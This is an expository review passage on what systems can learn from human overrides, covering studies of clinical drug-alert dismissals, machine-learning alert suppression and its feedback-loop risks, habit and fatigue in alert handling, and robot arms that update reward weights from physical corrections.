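Hospitals have good reason to want fewer alerts. Park and colleagues judged only 7.3% of the alerts in their Seoul sample clinically appropriate. The alerts that nearly everyone dismisses are the natural ones to remove first.

van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, asked whether a hospital could do this safely. They took the 24 interaction alerts that doctors overrode most often in one month, which made up 72% of all interaction overrides, and showed them to 18 physicians and six pharmacists. Each person said whether the hospital could switch off each alert everywhere without endangering patients. Not one of the 24 alerts got a unanimous yes, and the highest agreement was 13 people out of 24.

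The more often doctors overrode an alert, the more of the respondents wanted it removed. This could mean frequent overrides identify useless alerts, or only that people tire of the alerts they see most. The respondents' reasons are consistent with both explanations. Some said the alert was not serious. Others said it was well known, though some doctors may not know it. Others said they already monitored the effects of the combination, but monitoring varied across the hospital.

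The study measured opinion and did not follow patients. *Clinically relevant QTc prolongation due to overridden drug-drug interaction alerts* did look at what happened after overrides, for warnings about the QT interval. It reports that doctors rarely recorded an ECG after overriding these warnings, and that ECGs from before and after the overrides showed clinically relevant lengthening of the interval. A hospital that searched its records for harm before switching off this alert might find little, because few patients had the ECG that would detect it.

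Frequent overrides can instead identify alerts to investigate. Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues (2022), in *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, started from the most-overridden alerts at a hospital in Jeddah and proposed refining 14 and switching off four, which they expected to remove about 32% of all the alerts in the study. For a common alert about combining the heart drug clopidogrel with acid-reducing drugs, they also consulted the clinical literature and suggested downgrading the alert and moving patients off the two acid reducers of most concern. The study forecast the drop in alerts but did not test the effect on patients.

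Sometimes the right response to a high override rate is to keep the alert and repair it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompts nurses about patients with suicidal thoughts. It went off because of diagnoses such as depression in the patient's long-term problem list, when the reason for the current admission would have been a better trigger. Nurses may have dismissed it because of that mismatch.

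### Models that predict the next dismissal

A machine-learning model can be more selective than an on-off switch, because it can hide an alert from some doctors or for some patients and leave it on for the rest. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, describe an earlier model of theirs that could have suppressed 294,871 medication alerts, 54.1% of those in its test data, while hiding only 430 that clinicians had accepted. But only hidden alerts that clinicians had accepted count as errors, so if a doctor wrongly overrode a warning about a dangerous dose, hiding that warning counts as a success.

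The Taiwanese model from Poly and colleagues can also learn individual doctors' habits, because its inputs include identity codes for 227 physicians and 29 departments. The researchers conclude that acceptance depends heavily on the individual physician, no matter how accurate the alert is. Two doctors could therefore write the same risky prescription for similar patients, and only the one who usually accepts alerts would see the warning.

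Liu and colleagues were more cautious in their 2024 study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They trained a model on nearly three million alerts, of which staff had accepted 12.3%, and extracted readable rules describing when staff did not accept them. They then turned each rule into a suggestion about when an alert should not fire, for people to review. One suggestion was to stop warning about painkillers in pregnancy when the patient was on the ward for women who had just given birth, a change the hospital had already made.

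From 1,727 suggestions, the researchers classed 96 as helpful. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes that the hospital had made to its alerts, and clinicians endorsed another 20 in interviews. Together they would have removed 9.3% of the alerts. (The rest were not all wrong. For example, 425 of the 1,727 concerned alerts that the hospital had since retired.)

The match with past changes is weaker support than it seems, because Vanderbilt meets monthly to review alerts with low acceptance rates, so the committee's changes and the model's suggestions were based on the same clicks. The interviews were a more independent check, and they revealed serious errors. One suggestion was to silence an alert about patients who had screened positive for suicidal thoughts whenever the clinician had logged on under a particular psychiatric consultation department, because staff there often didn't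 accept it. The clinicians rejected this and said the pattern was a reason to retrain the staff. The model could not distinguish this rule from the one about the maternity ward using the log alone.

*AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (VUMC News, 2024), the centre's own account of the work, reports that the changes would cut pop-ups "while maintaining patient safety". But the study did not measure safety, and Liu and colleagues say the effect on patients is unknown.

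Live tests are rarer. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) reports one from a New York hospital system, where a model suppressed some of the alerts reminding clinicians to offer the shingles vaccine. The model was trained to predict whether a clinician would interact with the alert or order the vaccine at that visit. Response rates ranged from 0% to 92% across clinicians, so the model relied heavily on each clinician's own history. The researchers turned it on in alternate weeks for six weeks. It suppressed about 44% of the alerts, and clinicians ordered an average of 326.3 vaccines a week with the model on and 331.3 with it off.

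This design is much better than a simulation, because the hospital wants vaccine orders and the weeks without the model provide a comparison. Three weeks of each is very little data, though. The weekly counts varied so much while the model was on that they are consistent with a true loss of 30 orders a week, about 9%. A missed shingles reminder can also be given at the next visit, unlike a warning about a drug the patient will take tonight.

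In *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found ten studies up to May 2023 that applied AI methods to hospital medication alerts. Three reported clinical outcomes as well as statistical performance. Hospitals had put the AI-based alerts into practice in two of the studies, and nobody had tested any of the models on another institution's data.

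### Using the patient's history as the label

In a 2026 study, Masud and colleagues treat an allergy alert as probably false if the patient has already received the drug, regardless of what the clinician clicked. They suggest that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts on this basis.

The lower figure is easier to defend because it covers only alerts where the patient received the drug after the allergy went into the record. In the remaining 18%, staff had given the drug only before then, and if the drug is the recorded allergen, that earlier dose may have caused the reaction.

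Even the lower figure assumes that patients with no recorded reaction had none, which the study did not confirm. The label also depends partly on overrides, since many of these patients received the drug because a doctor had dismissed an earlier alert about it, perhaps without reading it. But giving the drug tested the doctor's judgement, and any reaction that was recorded is evidence the override itself could not provide. Masud and colleagues propose searching the clinical notes for such reactions. They also suggest exceptions for drugs such as vancomycin, which can cause a reaction in patients who tolerated it before.

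They also offer a milder alternative to suppression: showing the patient's history with the drug inside the alert. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a review from September 2026, discusses the bolder option of letting the system write to the allergy record itself, for instance by suggesting a downgrade for a patient who has taken amoxicillin without a reaction. This fixes the problem at its source if the inference is right, but spreads any error to everyone who later reads the record.

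| Approach | Label | What researchers measured | Check for missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off frequent overrides (24 interaction alerts) | Clinicians' opinions on the most-overridden alerts | Agreement on switching off | None |
| Refining frequent overrides (Jeddah) | Override counts, plus drug evidence | Expected cut in alerts | None after the change |
| Predicting responses (Taiwan) | Physician accepted or rejected | Accuracy of prediction | None |
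| "Do not fire when" rules (Vanderbilt) | Staff accepted or did not | Match with past changes, clinicians' views | Expert review only |
| Live suppression (New York) | Clinician interacted or ordered | Alerts, responses and vaccine orders | Weekly orders, no patient outcomes |
| Earlier doses (Alabama) | Patient had received the drug | Share of alerts with an earlier dose | None, tolerance assumed |

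### Why a suppressed alert leaves no evidence

Once a system hides an alert, clinicians can't accept it, override it or give a reason for their choice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that in their pilot they could not measure how clinicians would have responded to the hidden alerts. The problem grows when the system keeps learning. Theirs retrained every day, and one of its inputs was each clinician's recent response rate.

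Suppose a doctor ignores the shingles alert throughout a busy January, so the model gives her a low score and hides most of her alerts. In February she has time and would respond, but she sees few alerts. Her score then has little chance to recover, and without exceptions to the suppression, an alert could stay hidden permanently. The New York system did not suppress alerts at walk-in visits or at a patient's first primary-care visit, so doctors with low scores could still respond to some alerts and raise their scores.

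When a system shows a useless alert, the doctor's override is logged, but the log has no entry for a useful alert that the system hid. A system that learns only from the log will therefore keep getting evidence for showing fewer alerts and almost none for bringing one back.

The usual measures of success can't reveal the mistake either. Suppose doctors accept 10 of 100 alerts, and the hospital hides 40 they would have ignored. The acceptance rate rises from 10% to about 17%, even if several of the hidden alerts were about real dangers that tired doctors had been clicking past. Chen and colleagues report a 78% rise in their "signal-to-noise ratio", which compares vaccine orders with ignored alerts. Most of that rise came from removing ignored alerts, and orders did not increase.

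A hospital could keep showing a small random share of the alerts it would otherwise hide. It would then still collect doctors' responses to those alerts and could see when doctors had started to want one again. But if doctors had been dismissing a valid warning out of habit, they would probably dismiss it again, and the new dismissals would seem to confirm that hiding it was right.

To find out whether suppressing alerts does harm, the hospital has to look outside the alert log. It can have reviewers read the charts of patients whose alerts the system hid, or compare drug injuries between periods with and without suppression. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* begins to do this by tracking what doctors prescribed before and after a cut in specific alerts. Xie and colleagues advise managers to monitor later safety outcomes instead of a single override rate. If Vanderbilt had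 automatically adopted the rule about suicide risk, its alert log would have shown fewer dismissals and a higher acceptance rate, but a patient whom the psychiatric staff then failed to assess would have appeared in some other record, if at all.

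## A catheter alert in Singapore: telling habit and fatigue from judgement

A doctor can click past an alert, or pick a reason from a menu, without reading the alert. Some hospital systems also record how long each alert stayed on the screen, which may help separate considered overrides from automatic ones. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, combined these times with each doctor's earlier responses to look for habit in how doctors handled a single alert at a Singapore hospital campus.

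The alert was about urinary catheters, which can cause infections if they stay in too long. It appeared whenever a doctor opened the record of a patient whose catheter had been in for an extended period. The doctor could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or click "dismiss". The campus built the alert itself and launched it in March 2017, and the researchers collected responses from then until December 2018. They could therefore follow each doctor from the first time they saw the alert, which is impossible with an alert that doctors have been seeing for years.

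The alert appeared 66,049 times to 1,152 doctors, who dismissed it 91.2% of the time. They dismissed 72.5% of all the alerts in under three seconds and 13% in under one second. The mean time to handle an alert fell from 5.90 seconds at a doctor's first exposure to 2.43 seconds at the sixtieth.

### Turning past clicks into habit strength

Wang and colleagues gave each doctor a *habit strength*, a running measure between 0 and 1 of how consistently the doctor had dismissed the alert. It changes after every alert:

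$$H_{t+1} = H_t + a\,(\text{act}_t - H_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is habit strength when alert number $t$ appears, and $\text{act}_t$ is 1 if the doctor dismisses that alert and 0 if they answer it. The learning rate $a$ sets how much one response changes habit strength. Every doctor's habit strength starts at 0 because nobody had seen the alert before.

With $a$ = 0.05, one dismissal raises $H$ from 0 to 0.05, and a second raises it to 0.0975. Each further dismissal closes 5% of the remaining gap to 1, so after $n$ dismissals in a row $H$ equals $1 - 0.95^n$, which is about 0.51 after 14 dismissals and 0.95 after 60. If the doctor then answers one alert, $H$ drops only to 0.91, and another 14 dismissals bring it back to 0.95.

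The researchers did not estimate $a$ from the data but ran the analysis with values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. After 60 straight dismissals, these give a doctor a habit strength of 0.45, 0.95 and almost 1. Habit strength predicted the next response with all three values. When it was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were higher by "0.642 to 0.810 times", which would normally mean 64% to 81% higher. But the study's coefficients have symmetric confidence intervals, as expected for logarithms of odds rather than odds ratios. If the reported figures are logarithms too, the odds were about 1.9 to 2.2 times as high.

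On either reading, a doctor who dismisses 91% of alerts would dismiss about 94% to 96% after such an increase, and would answer roughly half as many as before. The association held for interns, residents, fellows and senior specialists. Stronger habit also predicted more dismissals within one, two and three seconds.

### Could considered decisions look the same?

The formula would give the same result for a doctor who reads every alert and dismisses each for a good reason as for one who dismisses them all unread. It measures consistency, and habit is one possible explanation. Wang and colleagues also tried simpler measures, such as a doctor's past dismissal rate, and got similar results.

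The alert's design produced much of the repetition. A dismissed alert came back the next time the doctor opened the record, while an answered one was supposed to stop. A doctor who opened a record five times in a morning and decided about the catheter on the fifth would add four dismissals and one answer to the log. Each patient's alerts averaged about 32 dismissals and three answers across the study. Doctors could therefore have reviewed every patient's catheter at some point despite the 91.2% figure, though the averages don't show that they did.

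As with the blood-pressure alert for kidney patients, a dismissal may only postpone a decision. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. The doctors typically were quick to dismiss several kinds of alert that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts*, a small observational study at an English hospital, prescribers were more likely to override alerts about blood-clot risk during ward rounds than at other times, so those who dismiss an alert during a round may intend to deal with it later.

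Wang and colleagues argue that a doctor who dismisses an alert in under a second is unlikely to have assessed its content. This is reasonable, but the catheter alert gave the same general guideline every time, so a doctor who had read it before needed only to recognise it. The decision depended on whether the patient still needed the catheter, and a doctor who had just examined the patient could know that before the alert appeared.

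The fall in handling time from 5.90 to 2.43 seconds has a similar weakness, because some of it could come from a change in which doctors were being timed. Doctors saw the alert about 57 times each on average, so many of them never saw it a sixtieth time. Those who did had seen more catheter patients or had left more alerts unanswered, and they may have been faster from the start.

### Comparing doctors with themselves

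Some doctors dismiss more alerts than others throughout their careers, perhaps because they trust computers less. That alone would make past dismissals predict future ones. To account for this, Wang and colleagues used a *fixed-effects* regression, which compares each doctor's responses when habit strength was high with the same doctor's responses when it was low. This was important because, in a related model, lasting differences between doctors accounted for about 72% of the otherwise unexplained variation in dismissal.

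The comparison rules out explanations based on a doctor's permanent traits, but not causes that change over time and last for several alerts. For example, a doctor with no habit at all might dismiss 98% of alerts in busy weeks and 70% in quiet weeks. If $H$ starts at the long-run average of 0.84 and $a$ is 0.05, $H$ will rise to about 0.93 after twenty alerts in a busy week and fall to about 0.75 after twenty alerts in a quiet week. High habit strength will then predict dismissal, even though workload caused both.

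Patients can have the same effect. If a patient needs a catheter, one doctor may dismiss the alert ten times during the stay, and each dismissal raises the habit strength that "predicts" the next. The regression controlled for how many alerts the doctor had received about the patient, the patient's age and length of stay, and other factors, but it had no measure of whether the patient still needed the catheter. A doctor could also have concluded after a month that the alert was useless, which is a judgement even if the doctor never reads the alert again.

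A comparison like this excludes doctors who dismissed every alert, because their responses never vary, and these may include the doctors with the strongest habits. The evidence on speed is also weaker within doctors than between them. When the researchers compared doctors with themselves, the link between habit strength and shorter handling time was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have shown that habit caused the dismissals.

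A sharper test would use only the first alert a doctor sees about each new patient. If habit strength from earlier patients still predicted dismissal, a decision already made about the current patient could not be the reason. Another test would be to change the alert's appearance, since habits depend on familiar cues. Wang and colleagues suggest periodic redesigns to counter habitual dismissal. One of the Australian doctors doubted the effect would last, saying that people stop noticing an alert of any colour after it appears 20 times in a day.

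### Watching whether doctors read

Wang and colleagues set out to test an idea from *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017), by Baysari and colleagues. The paper proposes that cues in the doctor's surroundings come to trigger the override, which the doctor then repeats with little conscious intention. Baysari and colleagues based this partly on watching doctors prescribe during ward rounds, where the doctors met so many alerts that they rarely read them.

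In an earlier ward-round study, according to HealthExec's *JAMIA* summary, doctors entered 96 medication orders, 48% of which triggered at least one alert, and they read 17% of the alerts. Senior doctors chose the drugs, sometimes calling them out from the bedside, while junior doctors typed the orders at computers in the hallway. A junior doctor who dismissed an alert may therefore have been following an instruction rather than acting out of habit or on an opinion about the drug.

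In *Junior doctors' prescribing work after hours*, junior doctors working after hours read 78% of 113 alerts but changed only six orders. Wang and colleagues cite what appear to be the same two reading rates, 17% and 78%, as a contrast between senior and junior doctors. But juniors also did most of the typing on the ward rounds, so the setting is a more likely explanation for the difference than seniority.

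The logs from the rounds and from after hours would look very similar to a learning system. Doctors nearly always ignored alerts on the rounds, and after hours they left about 95% of alerts without a change to the order, even though they read most of them. Santucci, Day and Baysari found much the same result in *Evaluation of hospital-wide computerised decision support in an intensive care unit*, where the reading rate fell between those two. Doctors there read fewer than half of 166 alerts and changed four orders.

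Response time might distinguish these groups, and an experiment tested what affects it. In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues had 127 university students enter 60 fictional prescriptions. Alerts appeared on 10%, 50% or 80% of them, depending on the student's group. Everyone then entered the same 20 prescriptions with the same ten alerts. Students from the 10% group spent a median of 15.6 seconds on each alert, compared with 10.8 and 10.2 seconds in the other two groups.

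Earlier exposure therefore made people faster, and since all the groups saw the same alerts, differences between alerts can't explain it. But speed did not make them less accurate. The three groups gave 87%, 91% and 86% correct responses, and time spent on an alert did not predict whether the response was right. Students were much better at overriding alerts that deserved it than at cancelling orders that were wrong, which suggests a bias towards the default response. They had little clinical knowledge and got no feedback on their mistakes. Even the quick groups took around ten seconds, so the experiment is weak evidence about the one-second dismissals in Singapore.

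### Too many alerts, or too long with the same one

People use "alert fatigue" for at least two processes. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate them in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. In *cognitive overload*, a clinician receives more information than they have the time or attention to sort, and uninformative alerts make this worse. In *desensitization*, a clinician responds less to a particular alert as it becomes familiar. A hospital would treat overload by removing uninformative alerts, and desensitization by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

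Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary-care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. From 2010 to mid-2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and diabetes tests, and about 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who would accept 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more.

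About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already received the same reminder for the same patient that year. Each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats was separately associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate. Drug alerts showed a similar but weaker pattern, though clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of those, so the rate had almost no room to fall.

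Acceptance did not depend on how many patients or visits a clinician had in a year. This finding about workload is narrow because the study compared clinicians' averages, and a high yearly total may mean only that someone works full time. The study did not compare the same clinician's responses in a rushed hour and a calm one. The Australian doctors described that difference, and even those who seldom felt alert fatigue said it set in when tasks piled up.

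To look for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly launched reminders month by month. Only one, a flu-vaccine reminder, showed an early peak followed by a fall, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. The test included only 46 clinicians, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) found few studies that measured acceptance at several points in time, so it remains unclear whether clinicians become desensitized to alerts.

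### How both studies can be right

The Singapore study found that dismissals tend to follow earlier dismissals, and the New York study found no general decline in acceptance. These findings are compatible because habit can affect clinicians differently. A clinician who accepts the first few flu reminders may go on accepting them automatically, while a colleague who dismisses the first few may go on dismissing them. The average acceptance rate can then stay flat even as each clinician becomes more predictable.

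In the New York data, when a clinician overrode the first reminder about a patient, that clinician overrode 87.9% of the repeats, compared with 51.9% when the clinician accepted the first one. Habit would produce such a gap, but so would a lasting fact about the patient, such as a refusal to be vaccinated.

Exposure also differed. Ancker and colleagues included a new reminder if at least ten clinicians had received it five or more times each. With $a$ = 0.05, five dismissals bring habit strength only to 0.23. In Singapore the alert returned every time a doctor reopened the record, so a doctor could dismiss it more than five times in a single day. Monthly averages would also blur any change completed within the first week or two.

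The two studies also measured different things. Ancker and colleagues had no response times, so their clinicians could have become much faster at closing a familiar reminder while accepting the same share as before. The Singapore alert went off about 35 times for each patient, an extreme case of the repetition that Ancker and colleagues found to matter. Its high dismissal rate may be due as much to that repetition as to habit.

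The 2026 interviews suggest that one doctor can move between these states. Some junior doctors said they failed to notice alerts that had become "part of the furniture". Others recognised an alert from its title or layout and closed it, often without feeling fatigued. Others found alerts hard to interpret, and the effort eventually led some of them to override by reflex. A new role or a mistake could break the pattern, but it tended to return.

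They had also learned from colleagues how to respond. One described watching others complain about alerts and click past them. If new doctors copy this, they can dismiss an alert automatically the first time they see it, when the formula still puts habit strength at 0. These accounts come from 20 volunteers, with no system data to check them against, and people may not accurately report what they do automatically.

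### What each cause leaves in a log

Over many alerts, the causes should leave different patterns. The table sets out what to expect from each if it acted alone.

| Cause of the dismissal | Response time | Repetition | Position in the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Short, even for a new patient | Same response across patients | Little change |
| Overload | Short, or long if the doctor tries to sort the alerts | More dismissals when several alerts arrive together | Worst when alerts cluster |
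| Desensitization | Shorter as the alert ages | More dismissals over weeks, including for new patients | Little change |
| Tiredness | Uncertain | Affects many kinds of alert | More default responses late in a shift, fewer after a break |
| Settled decision about a patient | Short after the first alert | Same response for that patient only | Little change |

Response time is the easiest of these to misuse. A very short response is good evidence that the doctor did not read the text on that occasion, but the experiment with students showed that a quicker response is not necessarily a worse one. A cut-off also does not carry over from one alert to another. Baysari, Zheng and colleagues cite a children's hospital where the median response time was 8 seconds, while doctors in Singapore dismissed more than half of the catheter alerts in under two seconds. A learner would do better to compare each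 response with the same doctor's usual time for the same alert. An unusually long response may mean that something caught the doctor's attention, though Newton and colleagues' interviews suggest that it can also mean the alert was confusing.

Repeated overrides are more useful to a learner when the log identifies patients. If a doctor dismisses an alert ten times for one patient and answers it promptly for the next, the ten dismissals probably reflect one decision, and a learner should not count them as ten. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that overrides became more likely with each additional alert, and suggests that this was partly because the alert also appeared at refills, when the patient might already be tolerating the drug. Acceptance was higher when more time had passed between prescriptions, especially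 beyond about 400 days. A learner can infer more from an override repeated after a long gap than from one repeated the same afternoon, because the old decision may no longer apply.

Position in the session is an imperfect measure of tiredness because patients also change over the day. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided this problem by studying a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. In the early afternoon, nurses who had worked for about six and a half hours took calls from the same pool as nurses who had just started. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, then tested whether the nurses who had worked longer more often gave their personal default, the rating each nurse most often chose for that type of call.

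They did not, and a comparison of calls before and after breaks also found no difference. In each main test, the data favoured "no effect" over the predicted effect by a factor of more than 22. The pilot data, however, had shown a pattern by time of day that could have been mistaken for fatigue. A learning system that gave less weight to every override made late in the day might be correcting for a change in the patients rather than for fatigue.

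The Swedish result may not apply to alerts. A nurse has to choose a rating on every call, whereas a doctor can dismiss an alert with one click, so tiredness can more easily affect the response. The junior doctors in Australia reported more fatigue at the end of a shift, but also at the very beginning, when they did not yet know enough about their patients to respond well. To separate the effect of tiredness from that of the mix of patients, a hospital could copy the Swedish design and compare doctors finishing a shift with doctors starting one, at the same hour and on the same ward.

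## A robot arm corrected by hand: separating intended from accidental changes

A push on a robot arm carries more information than a click on "dismiss" because it has a direction and a strength. But a push usually changes more than the person intended, and a robot that learns from every change will infer preferences the person does not have.

Losey and colleagues worked out how a robot can learn from a push while still carrying out the task. Their 2021 account combines conference papers from 2017 and 2018, both with Andrea Bajcsy as first author. They compare their method with *impedance control*, the most common way for a robot to respond to touch, in which the arm behaves as if springs held it to its planned path. The arm gives way when someone pushes it and returns to the same path when they let go, so anyone who wants the cup carried lower has to keep pushing until it arrives.

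### From a push to new weights

The learning robot starts with a guess at the person's feature weights and plans the path that scores highest under that guess. Suppose the guess gives no weight to keeping the cup near the table, so the robot carries the cup high and the person briefly pushes down on the arm.

The preference behind the push probably applies to the rest of the path as well. The robot therefore converts the force into an *intended trajectory*, an estimate of the path the person would have liked:

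$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U_h$$

Here $\xi_r$ is the planned path, and $U_h$ is the person's force at the moment of the push and zero otherwise. The number $\mu$ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix $A$ links each point on the path to its neighbours, so the path bends like an elastic band with both ends fixed. Without that link, the robot would shift only the point where the push happened.

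Next, the robot adds up each feature along both paths and compares the totals, written $\Phi$. If the intended path runs closer to the table than the planned one, the person probably cares more about closeness than the robot assumed. The robot adjusts its weights $\theta$ in proportion to the difference:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

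The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Losey and colleagues call this update the *all-at-once* rule because it adjusts the weight of every feature the push changed. The robot then plans a new path with the new weights, so one push can affect parts of the route the person never touched. For example, if someone pushes the robot away from one obstacle, it will also keep farther from the next.

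The rule comes from the noisily rational model with two additions. The first is a penalty for the person's own effort, which does not depend on the weights and so drops out of the final formula. The second is a bell-shaped initial belief about the weights, centred on the robot's starting guess. The learning rate $\alpha$ is the variance of this belief, so a robot that is less sure of its starting guess changes its behaviour more after a single push.

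Losey and colleagues first tested the method with ten people with technical backgrounds, who corrected an arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. Compared with impedance control, learning reduced the force people used, the time they spent pushing and the error in the arm's path. On a seven-point scale of how well the robot understood them, people gave the learning robot 5.1 and the impedance-controlled robot 1.7. They did not find the learning robot more predictable, and one person said that after a hard push it seemed to "fall into another mode". Each task had only one unknown weight, so an accidental change could not teach the robot anything about a second feature.

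### Why lowering the cup also tilts it

The arm in these studies has seven joints, whose angles determine both the height of the cup and its tilt, so a person who presses down on the arm tends to change both. To keep the cup level, the person would have to add a twist that cancels the tilt while the arm resists the push. Losey and colleagues call the accidental part of such a push an *unintended correction*. The bending step can magnify it, because the robot spreads the tilt to neighbouring points on the path and infers that the person wanted the cup tilted along that whole stretch.

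Suppose the robot scores two features from 0 to 1, the cup's closeness to the table and its tilt. It starts with a weight of 0 on closeness, which is wrong, and −0.5 on tilt, which is right because the person wants the cup upright. A downward push raises closeness by 0.6 and tilt by 0.2, and the learning rate is 0.5. Under the all-at-once rule, the closeness weight rises by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the tilt weight rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, to −0.4. The robot will now carry the cup lower, but it will also penalize tilt less. Five pushes with the same side effect would bring the tilt weight to zero, unless the person noticed the cup tilting and pushed again to correct it.

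To prevent this, Losey and colleagues proposed a *one-at-a-time* rule, which assumes that each push is about a single feature. Ideally, the robot would work out how its best path would change if only one weight changed, do this for every weight, and pick the one whose effect best matches the push. That takes too long while a person is holding the arm. The robot instead picks the feature that the push changed most and adjusts only that weight:

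$$i^* = \arg\max_i \left|\Delta\Phi_i\right|, \qquad \theta_{i^*} \leftarrow \theta_{i^*} + \alpha\,\Delta\Phi_{i^*}$$

Here $\Delta\Phi_i$ is the change in feature $i$ between the planned and intended paths. In the example, closeness changed most, so the robot learns about closeness and ignores the tilt.

| Weight | Before the push | After, all-at-once | After, one-at-a-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the table | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
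| Tilt of the cup | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.50 |

At every time step, the robot chooses again which feature the person meant to correct, so a person can fix the height first and the tilt afterwards. The features need comparable scales, though, or the robot would nearly always choose the one with the largest numbers.

The one-at-a-time rule can also discard the wrong part of a push. Suppose a clumsier push raises closeness by only 0.2 and tilt by 0.3. The all-at-once rule would raise the closeness weight by 0.1 and the tilt weight by 0.15, so the robot would learn something useful along with the mistake. The one-at-a-time rule would raise only the tilt weight, so the robot would learn nothing about the height, which the person was trying to correct.

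### Twelve people and two rules

The two rules gave the same result when a simulated person corrected the robot perfectly. A second simulated person tended to pull the cup towards their own body while lowering it. This person had to correct the all-at-once robot during an average of 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot, partly because the all-at-once robot kept learning to come closer and the person had to undo that change.

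The second user study had twelve participants, eleven of them with technical backgrounds. Each participant used both rules on each of two tasks. In one task, the robot carried the cup too high, and only its table weight was wrong. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle, so both weights were wrong. The researchers showed each participant the robot's path and the desired path, and explained how the robot would interpret corrections.

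| Measure | Only the table weight wrong | Both weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and correct weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Cup angle on the learned path | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Height on the learned path | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |

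Participants rated the one-at-a-time robot as better at learning what they meant to change and less likely to learn things they then had to undo. But the rule did not significantly reduce the force or time they put into corrections, and they did not feel significantly more successful at teaching the task.

When only the height was wrong, the one-at-a-time rule protected the cup weight, which was already right, but the robot learned the table weight less well. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule helps more as the teaching task becomes more complex. Clumsy pushes may also have contributed to the poorer learning. If a downward push tilted the cup more than it lowered it, the robot learned nothing from that push about the table weight, the only weight it needed to learn in this task.

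The researchers assigned the goals, so the study measured whether a robot could recover a preference that the participant had just been shown. People may be less sure of their own preferences, or may change them as they watch the robot. Participants also knew which rule the robot was using and could have adapted their pushes to it, for example by fixing one feature at a time.

### What the rules take for granted

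Both rules assume that people push because the robot is doing something wrong. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, cite their earlier finding that people tend to intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot appears more competent. A robot that learned from an unnecessary push would move away from behaviour that was already acceptable.

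The rules also assume that the intended path is better than the planned one, which is a fairly modest assumption because the new path need not be the best. A person who grabs an arm just before it hits something may only be steering it to safety, not showing it how to do the task. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, therefore treats the corrected motion only as better than the motion it replaced, whereas some other methods treat a correction as a demonstration of the task. In tests on 876 corrections from 120 people, these comparisons were particularly useful for working out the person's goal, and the robot's motion before the correction helped to predict when people would step in.

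Losey and colleagues say the method would need a different way of estimating the intended trajectory to handle preferences about timing, such as wanting the arm to slow down near the end. Their studies also used only two or three features, all easy to understand. With twenty features, a push would probably change many of them, and the largest change would be a weaker clue to what the person meant.

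Speech can help the robot find the feature a person had in mind. In *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a person turns a simulated car's steering wheel and says something like "Stay far from the cones!" A language model marks the features the remark is about and suggests how their weights should change. The robot then lets those weights move freely and holds the others close to their old values. Unlike the one-at-a-time rule, this allows a single correction to be about two features. Abi Nader and colleagues report that the method reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with alternatives that included learning from physical corrections alone. But the language model can mark only features already on the robot's list.

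### A push about something missing from the robot's list

Suppose the robot has a feature for the cup's distance from the table but none for its angle. A person twists the arm to set the cup upright, and the twist also lowers the cup slightly. Distance from the table is the only feature that changed, so both update rules will adjust its weight. The one-at-a-time rule doesn't prevent this error because it always picks a feature from the robot's list.

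Bobu and colleagues wanted the robot to detect when none of its available reward functions explains a push. From each push, the robot estimates $\beta$, the measure of the person's reliability in the noisily rational model, and treats it as confidence in its own list of features. If some weighting of those features explains the push well, the person looks rational and $\beta$ is high. If every weighting makes the push look almost random, $\beta$ is low, which suggests that the person cares about something missing from the list.

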